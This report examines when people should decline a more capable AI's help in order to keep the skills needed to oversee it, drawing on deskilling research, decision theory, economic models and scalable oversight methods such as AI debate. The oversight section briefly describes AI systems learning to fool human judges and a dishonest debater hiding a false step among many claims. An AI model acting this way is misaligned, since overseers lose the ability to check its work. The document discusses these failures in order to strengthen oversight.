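# Declining to Consult a More Capable AI in Order to Preserve Human Understanding

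## The choice not to ask a better adviser

Holding back means choosing not to consult an available AI that would probably answer better, in order to keep or build a human ability. For example, when a software service starts to fail, the engineer responsible for it can give the error logs to an AI model and probably have the cause within minutes. Or she can work on the fault alone for an hour first, reading code and documentation, and turn to the AI only if she gets stuck. If nothing matters except repairing the service today, she should ask the AI at once. The argument for waiting is that the hour teaches her how the parts of the system fit together, and she may need that knowledge to notice when an AI gives a wrong diagnosis.

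Some engineers already choose not to consult an AI that could help them. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. They estimated that they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, a figure now out of date after more than a year of new models. One participant occasionally chose not to use Claude even for problems it could certainly solve, because it "helps me keep myself sharp". Another pointed out that anyone who debugs a hard fault by hand reads plenty of unrelated code and builds a model of the whole system in the process. Claude goes straight to the problem, so much of that reading no longer happens. Anthropic did not test anybody's skills, so the study does not establish whether holding back has the benefits people hope for.

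When should researchers, overseers and institutions choose not to consult a more capable AI? They would be giving up a better answer now to protect people's later unaided performance, meaning how well they do a task without AI. Unaided performance can fall even while the work people produce with AI improves. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, warns that good results with AI may hide such a loss among doctors.

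The loss comes in two forms. Deskilling is losing a skill because a machine now does the work that exercised it. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work from the start of training. *AI In Dental Education*, a commentary on how dentists train, follows an article in *Nature Medicine* in associating deskilling with experienced clinicians and never-skilling with students. Experienced people may notice their skill slipping, but a student who never had the skill has nothing to compare with. One senior engineer at Anthropic, who had learned to program "the hard way", could tell what a right answer should look like, and thought a beginner would now need a lot of deliberate effort to learn to do the same.

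Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it affects people whose skills are intact. A doctor may miss a tumour because no alert appeared, or may drop a correct judgement in favour of wrong advice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes this from lost skill, and both from being out of the loop, where a competent expert has not followed what is going on. Practice without AI should help with lost skill, but it may do little for an expert who defers to the machine out of habit. Gan and Gan cite earlier research in which neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

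Oversight means checking an AI's work or conduct, with the power to correct or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that this power is of little value unless overseers also understand enough to recognise when to use it.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The worry is much older than language models. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) for industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. In her argument, a designer considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, this means watching the machine do the routine work and taking over when something goes wrong, so the operator handles the rare and difficult cases.

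The routine work, however, was also the operator's practice. Bainbridge notes that an experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes the output swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching an automatic system may have become an inexperienced one. When this operator takes over, something is probably already wrong with the plant, and the job calls for more skill than usual. The operator will also find it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

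Knowledge also fades without use. People easily recall what they use often, and Bainbridge argues that operators develop working knowledge of a plant only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practical exercises cannot replace this experience. She also notes a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Decades later, this problem came to be called never-skilling.

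Bainbridge gives two reasons why an operator cannot just watch the machine and call for help instead of taking over. People cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens, however motivated they are. And if the designer installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what grounds a human should reject its decisions. She calls this "an impossible task". Practice can slow the loss of skill, but it does not solve the second problem, because even a well-practised operator may judge worse than the machine.

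Bainbridge proposes modest remedies. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, which is in effect holding back, or they could practise on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so for those she recommends training in general strategies. She ends with what she calls perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

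*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to office work, where people who used to write documents or code now evaluate what an AI has written. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply it to AI agents, which carry out long series of steps with little direction, and sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". The part of Bainbridge's argument about time pressure fits AI less well. Her operators often had minutes or seconds to act, and she thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. Someone who reviews an AI's code or research can usually stop and think. Mitchell and colleagues would answer that reviewers still face time pressure, because agents produce plans, actions and text faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. In both settings, knowledge fades through disuse whether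 or not people are under time pressure.

Skills can fade even when no one is careless. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. The organisation foresees that unused skills will fade, and it pays for the amount of practice that minimises the combined cost of practice, training and missed errors. A better checker leaves fewer errors for staff to catch while it is running, so each extra hour of practice is worth less and the organisation pays for fewer hours. In their numerical illustration, staff with the weakest checker keep up all their routine practice, and catch 86.8 percent of errors with the checker and 75.0 percent when it first breaks down. Staff with the strongest checker do no routine practice, and catch 99.3 percent with it and 21.5 percent when it first breaks down.

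Over a long run of good and bad periods, the organisation with the strongest checker still misses fewer errors, 8.8 percent against 15.0 percent. So by its own standard, lowest expected cost, it was right to let the skill lapse. Whether it was right by any other standard depends on how serious the errors during a breakdown are. These figures come from parameters that Gan and Gan chose, not from data supplied by an organisation. The closest real observation they offer is a colonoscopy study in which doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after AI assistance was introduced. The study could not isolate the cause.

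### Three reasons for holding back

The engineer with the failing service could have any of three reasons for working alone first. These reasons are easy to confuse, and they call for different kinds of practice.

She may want to stay able to oversee the AI. Even when it is available and working, she has to notice when it is wrong. A security engineer at Anthropic recalled Claude proposing something "really smart in the dangerous way", as a very talented junior colleague might, that only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision": using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that heavy use may wear away. One employee worried less about no longer being able to do the work independently than about no longer being able to use AI safely.

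If this is her reason, the engineer can still use the AI in her practice. She could write down her own diagnosis, then ask for the AI's and study the cases where the two differ. She should spend her time on the kinds of fault where a wrong answer would look convincing. The reason doesn't apply where her skill makes no difference, either because a simple test would expose the error anyway or because no human reviewer could catch it.

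Alternatively, she may want to be able to work when the AI is absent or fails. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people build skill with AI, accepts that routine skill loss looks harmless if the AI is always available and reliable, but says the danger lies where the tool is weakest or missing. Gaube and colleagues call the human's task in these situations "handover" and distinguish it from error detection, which is what the supervising engineer does. Training for handover means practising with the AI switched off, at realistic speed, with enough people to cover an outage.

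One Anthropic engineer admitted to losing skills but wasn't worried, since they could come back if anyone needed them. They might come back too late. In a hypothetical example from Gan and Gan, a team needs a skill level of 1 to catch enough errors, loses 10 percent of its skill each period, and must wait four periods before new training takes effect. During an outage, it has to make four rounds of decisions with the skill it already has. If it starts at 1, its skill drops to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have 1 left in the last round, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. Manual work during the outage might restore some skill, which would lower the requirement. There are also alternatives to keeping human skill in reserve. Bainbridge advised shutting a plant down automatically wherever that is simple and cheap. Gan and Gan note that an organisation may be able to postpone the decision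 or use a second, independent checker, in which case it may need little or no human reserve.

Or the engineer may value understanding for its own sake. Another Anthropic employee, who had programmed for 25 years, said that feeling competent at it was a core part of their professional satisfaction. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to the people who have it. Pleasure in a craft is close to valuing understanding, but not quite the same. A person who only wants to know why the service failed may be satisfied by a clear explanation from the AI. She has a reason to hold back only if she also values finding out for herself. Unlike the other two reasons, this one would still apply if the AI were perfectly reliable. It also gives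 an employer much weaker grounds for making practice compulsory.

Keeping the reasons apart also helps in answering objections. One Anthropic engineer rejected the worry about getting rusty because it assumes that programming will some day go back to the way it was before AI. That is a fair reply to people preparing for AI to disappear, but it doesn't address oversight, which requires the skill while the AI is doing the work. Others compared AI to the programming languages that freed engineers from managing memory by hand, a skill that few now miss. But hardly anyone checks a compiler's output for mistakes, while more than half of the staff in Anthropic's survey said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to Claude. The comparison gets stronger as AI's work needs less checking.

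### Choices that resemble holding back

Holding back is narrower than refusing to use AI. The engineer who occasionally works through a problem without Claude may use it for everything else, and her practice may make that use safer. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies an argument much like Bainbridge's to AI and says explicitly that this is not an argument against adopting the technology. It recommends that institutions require structured practice without the system.

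Holding back is also different from slowing AI development, which concerns how fast companies build more capable systems rather than how people use a system that already exists. A person could favour either without the other.

People most often confuse holding back with distrusting a particular answer. Someone who holds back expects the AI's answer to be better and still declines it. Anthropic's staff had many ordinary reasons for not using Claude, such as when the task would take less than ten minutes anyway or Claude lacked background knowledge about the team's code. In those cases they expected to do as well or better alone, so they gave nothing up.

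The European Commission's *Article 14*, the human oversight provision of the EU's AI Act, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, or to disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and the earliest will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The Act also requires organisations to give the oversight role to competent people but, as Gan and Gan observe, it does not specify how those people are to stay competent once the AI does the routine work.

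## When free advice is worth refusing

Free advice should never hurt someone who weighs it properly, since she can always ignore it. The statistician I. J. Good proved a version of this in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967). An engineer who works alone for an hour before asking the AI seems to act against Good's theorem, so it matters which of its assumptions fails in her case.

### What Good proved

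Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces Good's problem to a puzzle about betting by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A bettor might know only that the champion jockey will ride a horse called Eclipse, or she might know much more. Each set of facts gives its own probability that Eclipse will win, and both calculations are correct. Ayer asked why she should prefer the probability based on more facts. Good answered that she can expect to do at least as well with it, and possibly better. Frank Ramsey had already proved much the same thing in a note he never published, and Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931.

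The engineer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the database is at fault and a 40 percent chance that the network is. Repairing the right part is worth 100 and repairing the wrong part is worth nothing. Without advice, she repairs the database and expects 60. If an AI names the true cause 90 percent of the time, whichever it is, and she repairs the part it names, she expects 54 from the nights when the database is at fault and 36 from the nights when the network is, for a total of 90.

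In general, let the Hᵢ be the possible states of the world, the Eₖ the possible answers, and uᵢⱼ the value of act j in state i. Good's inequality is

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ|Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ|Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

The left side is what she expects if she hears the answer before picking the best act, and the right side is what she expects if she picks one act in advance and keeps to it. The left side cannot be smaller, because she could pick that same act after every answer. The two sides are equal when no answer would change her mind. For example, if the AI were right only 55 percent of the time, she would repair the database whatever it said and would still expect 60.

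The theorem is about her expected results, so a good adviser may still mislead her on a particular night. It also assumes that she gives the advice its proper weight. If she automatically followed the AI that is right 55 percent of the time, she would expect to be right 55 percent of the time, and would have done better not to look. Automation bias can therefore make free advice harmful, but the remedy is to weigh the advice better, and a person who did so would have no reason left to refuse it.

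Philosophers have found other exceptions. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with 60 positions and no markings, which an observer can read only to within one position. She can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the hand is on an odd number, or for the same bet on even. If the hand is at 53 and she looks, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so she bets on even and loses. The same happens wherever the hand is, and she can work this out beforehand, so she should not look. The example is contentious because it requires that she cannot tell exactly what evidence she has received. The theorem can also fail for people whose attitude to risk departs from expected utility, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not hold for people whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities.

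The engineer's reason for not asking is simpler than any of these. Good's proof assumes that looking doesn't change the value of each act. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She could read a plot summary for free, but it would reveal the villain and spoil the novel's suspense. Similarly, once the engineer has read the AI's diagnosis of a hard fault, she can no longer find the cause herself, and she loses whatever the search would have taught her. If what she would learn by working alone is worth more than 30 to her on later faults, then 60 plus that benefit is more than the 90 she expects from asking, and she should work alone.

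So Good's theorem stands, but the advice was not free. Ahmed and Salow point out that advice is "free" only if taking it has no drawbacks, including lost opportunities such as the chance to practice. Good's reasoning also partly supports holding back. Her skill gives her evidence about future AI answers, so passing up one piece of evidence now may preserve her access to many more later.

### How much practice is worth its cost

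A simple model, made for this report as an illustration, shows how the costs and benefits of holding back fit together. Someone deals with a steady stream of similar cases. She does a share x of them unaided, and checks the AI's work on the rest. Her skill S is a number between 0 and 1, the probability that she notices a catchable error, meaning an AI error that a sufficiently skilled human could notice. In each period she loses a fraction d of her skill and gains k·x·(1 − S) from practice, so she learns less from each case as she gets better. Her skill settles where gain equals loss:

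kx(1 − S) = dS, so S = kx / (d + kx)

Each unaided case costs her g in extra time and in the worse answer she gives. Each case the AI handles has a probability p of containing a catchable error, which costs L if she misses it. Compared with leaving everything to the AI and having no skill with which to check it, the net value per case is

V = −xg + (1 − x)pLS

Is it worth holding back at all? When x is very small, S is close to kx/d. The first few unaided cases therefore cost xg and save about pL·kx/d, and they are worth doing if

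pLk/d > g

If this condition fails, more practice will not help, because each additional case she does herself brings less benefit than the last. Her skill rises more slowly as it approaches its limit, and each case she does herself leaves one fewer AI case to check. The condition depends as much on k/d, the speed of learning relative to forgetting, as on how often the AI errs. Researchers can estimate d by retesting people who have stopped practising, and g by comparing the results of aided and unaided work.

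Setting the slope of V to zero gives the best share:

x = (d/k) · (√[(1 + k/d) · pL/(pL + g)] − 1)

Suppose d = 0.05, k = 0.20 and g = 1, and a missed error is 500 times as bad as handling a case unaided, so L = 500. If 2 percent of AI-handled cases contain a catchable error, then pLk/d is 40, far above g, and she should handle about 28 percent of her cases alone. She then catches 53 percent of the catchable errors in the rest. If only one case in a thousand contains such an error, pLk/d is 2, still above g, but she should handle only about 7 percent alone, and she catches 23 percent of the catchable errors in the rest. If fewer than one in two thousand do, she should use the AI for every case.

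| Share done unaided (x) | Skill (S) | Net value per case, p = 0.02 | Net value per case, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 0.22 | 1.96 | 0.03 |
| 0.28 | 0.53 | 3.52 | −0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 2.83 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

A little practice brings more than half of the possible benefit when errors are frequent. When they are rare, even the best amount brings almost nothing, and a person who keeps up the old routine of 28 percent is worse off for it. The best share in this example never exceeds 31 percent, however large L becomes, because practice only helps with the cases she leaves to the AI.

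Holding back looks worse than it is because the losses come before the benefits. Suppose she starts with a skill of 0.80 because she did everything unaided before the AI arrived. If she now delegates everything, she gains 8.0 per case in the first period, since she still has the skill to catch most errors and gives up nothing for practice. If she holds back on 28 percent of cases, she gains only about 5.5. Full delegation stays ahead for 14 periods, so anyone who compared the two policies after a short trial would wrongly choose it. By the end of those 14 periods her skill has halved, and full delegation then falls behind permanently.

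*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) has a comparable model, in which practice builds skill, disuse erodes it, and people rely more on whichever has been performing better, themselves or the AI. In this model, the long-run risk comes from that feedback, not from AI assistance itself. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) describes a model by Caosun and Aral in which, as in Gan and Gan's, foresight does not always prevent the loss. Caosun and Aral call this an "augmentation trap".

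The value of practice also depends on whether a skilled human could catch the AI's errors. The model's p is the rate of catchable errors only, so it can fall from 0.02 to 0.001 in two ways. The AI may improve until it errs in one case in a thousand, or it may still err in one case in fifty but produce work so hard to follow that a skilled human could notice only one error in twenty. The best share of practice is 7 percent either way, but in the second case the AI is as dangerous as before and practice no longer protects well against it. The danger of an AI is therefore not in itself a reason to refrain from consulting it. If no errors are catchable, p is zero and practice does nothing for oversight, although she might still want it for outages or for its own sake.

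The model leaves out a good deal. Simulators and old cases with known answers would let her practise without losing g on live work, which weakens the argument for declining the AI's advice on real cases. Gan and Gan allow for this substitution in their own model, but note that someone has to check, task by task, whether designed exercises cover the range of problems that routine work brings. She may also learn something from the cases the AI handles, and her unaided answers should improve as her skill grows, which would lower g.

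If one skilled reviewer on a team checks the work of twenty colleagues, her practice protects all of it, and the others may be able to let their skills go, though the team then depends heavily on her. A harder problem is that a reviewer who learned the subject from the same AI, or who relies on the same mistaken documentation, will tend to miss exactly the errors the AI makes, so her real chance of catching them is lower than her test scores suggest. Errors may also arrive in clusters, for instance after a faulty update, and the average loss per case is a poor guide to the damage when a hundred arrive in one night.

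An organisation might aim for a minimum level of detection whenever its automated checker fails, rather than for the lowest expected cost. In Gan and Gan's simulation, requiring organisations to catch at least half of the errors during these outages adds nothing to costs for those with the two weaker checkers, and about 15 percent for the one with the strongest. Organisations can also make up for some lost skill by flagging work more readily. If the organisation with the strongest checker raises its false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent during an outage, it catches 50.6 percent of errors at the start instead of 21.5 percent, but it also holds up much more good work.

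### Believing an answer and understanding it

So far, skill has mattered only because it helps people catch errors. Philosophers have argued over a related question, whether we should simply believe a human expert who knows better than we do or try to see for ourselves.

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski defends a strong form of deference modelled on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that an authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons" rather than merely adding to them. She calls this preemption. The reason also applies whatever the authority believes, so if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite. This deference is justified by my own conscientious judgement that believing the authority makes me more likely to end up with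 beliefs that survive my careful reflection.

A superior AI could plausibly meet that condition on some tasks. It is debatable whether an AI has beliefs in the sense Zagzebski needs, but a long record of correct diagnoses could give the engineer the same kind of reason to accept its output. But preemption only covers what she should believe once she has the AI's answer, so she can accept Zagzebski's view in full and still wait from nine o'clock until ten to ask.

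Preemption fits badly with oversight, however. Suppose a fault has two equally likely causes, the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the engineer is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Even when they disagree, the AI is probably right, so her own opinion does not change which repair she should try. But the chance that the AI is wrong is about 5 percent when they agree and about 21 percent when they disagree, so an overseer with limited time should focus on the disagreements. If she has replaced her own reasons with the AI's verdict, she puts the risk at 10 percent every time and cannot tell which cases most need checking.

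An overseer will find it even harder to accept that the content of a belief should make no difference. A patient whose doctor has always been sensible should stop trusting her if she prescribes 4,000 pills. The patient needs no medical training to see that, but an overseer may need a lot of training to see that an AI's research or code is absurd. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that preemption has especially bad results where a person and an authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. An engineer who has correctly worked out the cause of a problem, and then hears the AI confirm it, would have to replace her explanation with a report that the AI agrees.

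Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony* (2013) surveys several answers to the narrower question of whether there is something wrong with relying on other people's word about morality. One answer is that people should try to gain moral understanding and use it in their judgements, instead of trusting what others tell them. Hills treats this understanding as a set of abilities, such as giving and following moral explanations and drawing conclusions from them. If that is right, nobody can give it to someone else just by telling them the answer. A friend can tell me that a promise does not bind me in some situation, and I may then know it, but that does not make me able to judge the next promise.

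Applying her argument about ethics to software takes an extra step, but the account of understanding as ability fits engineering rather well. An engineer needs to be able to explain the next fault, and being told "the database is at fault" does not give her that ability. Some philosophers, however, hold that testimony can transmit understanding. An AI can also give reasons for its verdicts, answer questions about those reasons and set exercises, which is a large part of what a teacher does.

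It also does not follow that the engineer should refuse the diagnosis. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts Hills's claim that testimony gives knowledge at best, but objects that this does not show we would understand more by disregarding it. Relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being harmful. The engineer could read the diagnosis and then spend an hour working out why it is correct. The objection succeeds if she does that, and if it teaches her as much as searching for the cause would have. Hills gives a reason to want understanding, but whether refusing an answer is a good way to get it is an empirical question that philosophy cannot settle.

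### Expertise that other people rely on

In the model, the engineer bears all the loss from the errors she misses, but real employees rarely do. In the earlier case with p = 0.02, the best share of unaided work is 28 percent, but an engineer who bears only a tenth of the loss will choose about 15 percent. If she bears a hundredth, pLk/d is 0.4, which is less than g, so she will do no unaided work. Organisations have the same incentive. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation with a middling checker catches 50 percent of its errors when the checker first fails if it bears all the harm from them, but only 23 percent if it bears 30 percent of the harm.

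Much of what people learn by working things out also helps strangers. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses an example close to the engineer's. Someone who tracks down a rare fault benefits mostly from getting her own system working again. If she posts her findings on a public site such as Stack Overflow, many other developers benefit, but she gains little. Shared knowledge is what economists call a public good, because people can use it without contributing to it. Asking an AI instead is a reasonable choice for each person, but it shrinks the stock of knowledge that everyone uses.

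Their model has two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everybody, like knowing how a disease works. Specific knowledge concerns one person's situation, like one patient's symptoms. A good decision needs both. When people make an effort to learn, they find out about their own situation and also add a little to general knowledge, but they choose their effort only for the private benefit. Writing Q for the stock of general knowledge, E for everyone's combined effort, λ for how much effort adds and w for how much the world changes each period, the stock develops as

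1/Qₜ₊₁ = 1/(Qₜ + λE) + w

In the model, people's effort to learn adds to a stock of general knowledge, and part of that stock becomes obsolete as the world changes. The AI gives people accurate advice about their own situations, so they rationally make less effort, and later generations inherit less general knowledge. Their own effort is then less useful, because specific facts are of little use to people who cannot interpret them. As a result, they make even less effort.

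Whether this spiral ends in what Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The dividing line is an effort elasticity of 4, meaning that a 1 percent fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by 4 percent. When general knowledge is already scarce, halving the stock reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 6, people's actual effort falls to an eighth, so the stock dwindles to nothing. With an elasticity of 2, their effort falls only to a half, and the stock recovers. Above an elasticity of 4, general knowledge can collapse in a society that starts with little of it, and once the AI's accuracy passes a threshold, it collapses in every society. Below 4, it doesn't collapse, but more accurate AI still lowers the long-run stock.

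In both cases, under a mild technical condition, long-run welfare falls once AI accuracy passes a certain level, and it falls towards zero when the AI is extremely accurate. This result depends on the assumption that advice about a person's own situation is useless without human general knowledge. That is reasonable for an AI that reports a patient's condition to a doctor who then decides on the treatment, but much less reasonable for an AI that also understands the disease and recommends the treatment itself. People might then know very little and still make good decisions as long as the AI was right, and the danger would be errors that nobody could catch.

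Acemoglu and colleagues also work out how a regulator could respond when collapse is possible. The best policy of the kind they consider begins with a period without AI advice, to rebuild general knowledge, and then permanently limits the AI's accuracy if it exceeds the best level. A plain-language summary from the MIT Stone Center describes this two-phase policy as in general necessary, but the paper shows that the initial ban is unnecessary if general knowledge starts high enough. The paper also judges policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so the ban does not lower a policy's calculated welfare, however many years it lasts. People living through the ban might judge it differently. A gentler remedy in the same model is to pool and share human knowledge better, which always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

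*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) makes five criticisms of the model. Its division of knowledge into two kinds is fixed, it assumes that AI cannot produce general knowledge, nobody has measured the elasticity its result depends on, people have often raised similar alarms before, and the remedy is politically unrealistic. The missing measurement is the most damaging, since without it nobody can say which side of the line any profession falls on. The article also cites a 25 percent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, but treats this as partial evidence. A fall in posts does not show how much of the lost material was new.

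Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate the criticism about AI-made knowledge. They extend their model so that AI adds to general knowledge on its own, as it can in fields where a machine can check the results, such as games or formal proofs. General knowledge then never disappears completely, although more accurate personal advice still reduces it. In such fields, AI might add more knowledge than is lost when people contribute less.

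Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike and that the generations do not overlap. Real societies have older people who teach younger ones, and Robbins argues that including them would change the model's main results about stability. Differences between people matter particularly for declining AI advice, because if one person's discovery of an AI error can warn every other user, a minority who keep their skills may be enough, provided that somebody pays them and the next generation can still learn from them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the next generation could, since juniors learn from narrow, repetitive tasks, which people are most likely to hand to AI first.

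A minority of experts would also help less if they all drew on the same source. A second model, from *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), covers AI systems that collect people's beliefs and feed them back to people. In this model, systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve learning, but replacing them with a single global system worsens people's knowledge of at least one subject.

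The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that competitive firms will not pay for general training, because a trained worker can take the skill to a rival. Singh and colleagues apply this to AI with a model in which a firm decides how much to involve workers whom the AI outperforms. If workers cannot leave, the firm involves its least skilled workers most, since they have the most to learn and it may need them when the AI fails. If workers can leave but give little weight to what a job would teach them, the firm involves them less than it otherwise would, as Becker would expect. But if they choose jobs largely for the skills they would build, and firms cannot compete on pay, a firm may offer practice to attract them. It then tends to favour workers whose skill is already close to the AI's, so the beginners who most need practice may get less of it.

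## What AI oversight needs from human judges

How much an overseer should practise depends on how much skill oversight will still require once AI systems outperform her. Researchers have tried for years to reduce the skill required. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The term also refers to the methods meant to solve this problem. All of them rely at some point on a judge, a person or weaker model that decides whether the AI did well. Developers can use the judge's verdicts as the reward that trains the AI, so an AI that can fool the judge may learn to do so.

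No existing method lets anyone judge work of any difficulty. If one did, the engineer with the failing service wouldn't need to practise diagnosis for the sake of oversight, though she might still want to for outages. These methods differ in how much they leave for the human to do.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two equally strong AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

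The first example in "AI Safety via Debate" is a question about where to go on holiday. One AI suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The AI arguing for Alaska objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the other answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge then has to decide only how long a passport takes, the last point still in dispute, rather than compare all the beaches and temperatures in the world.

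As a second example, suppose an AI states how many prime numbers there are below a million and gives a separate count for each half of the range. Its opponent says which half is wrong. They keep halving the disputed range until, after about 20 rounds, a single number is left. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. In complexity theory, a judge who checks answers directly can handle the class of problems called NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can handle PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in many board games and that most theorists believe is much larger. Irving and colleagues present this complexity result as an analogy, since people are less reliable than algorithms.

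Several of the worries they list concern the judge. They imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Both debaters accept that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. One then denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that this debater has contradicted himself.

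Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy, and it should. A mathematician would add that left adjoints are unique only up to isomorphism, meaning that two of them can differ in ways that usually don't matter. The omission does no harm here, but in another argument a missing qualification could reverse the verdict, and a judge who follows only the logic would depend on one of the debaters to mention it. Irving and colleagues thought that debate would work above some threshold of judging ability, but left open whether people are above it. The remedies they suggest if people fall short include selecting better judges, teaching people to judge and taking a majority vote.

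### Long arguments and recursive help

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value, and the first AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, which calls a software library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A human can then check the version without reading the rest of the code.

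This only works if the reviewer can find the mistake. A dishonest author could break an easy claim into a hundred difficult ones, including one false claim that neither AI can identify. The reviewer may be sure that something is wrong but have only a one in a hundred chance of picking the false step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in earlier debate experiments without anyone designing it.

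In prover-estimator debate, the reviewer estimates how likely each step is to be true, say 99 percent for each of the hundred, instead of having to find the false one. The author must then pick one of these estimates and argue that it is too high or too low. If she can't locate the flaw either, she has no estimate she can reliably attack. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest reviewer can win on average against a dishonest author without using much more computation than she does.

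Some correct arguments fail too. If a conclusion depends on all of a hundred steps, a one percent doubt about each may be enough to make the argument fail. Its author then has to find a sturdier argument, such as a set of tests that together make it likely that the program works even if no single test is conclusive. If none exists, the protocol rejects a true answer. The first version of the paper defined this sturdiness incorrectly, which invalidated its main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects the error. A person still judges the small claims at the end, and the theory uses her answers as the standard of truth, so it gives no protection if she judges them badly.

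Other methods give the human a larger part. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes "factored cognition", in which a person splits a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. Amplification repeats this process. An AI answers the subquestions, the person assembles an overall answer, and developers train the AI on the result so that it can help with harder questions. Irving and colleagues point out that debate can still work where people cannot think of good enough subquestions. An engineer who can split "why did the service fail?" into the right subquestions already has much of the skill of diagnosis, so amplification probably depends more on practised people than debate does.

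Researchers test such methods with an experiment called sandwiching, which uses a model whose ability falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get good answers with the model's help, and researchers compare their answers with the experts'. Bowman and colleagues tried the simplest method, an ordinary chat with an unreliable model. Participants did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did unaided, so they must have rejected at least some of its mistakes. But the experiment needs experts who can answer the questions correctly. If nobody could do that any more, researchers could not tell whether a new oversight method worked.

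### Experiments with human judges

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people judged debates about science fiction stories they had not read. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Two debaters who had the full story argued for different answers to a hard comprehension question, one right and one wrong. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had verified as genuine. In a comparison condition called consultancy, the judge questioned a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges chose correctly in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies.

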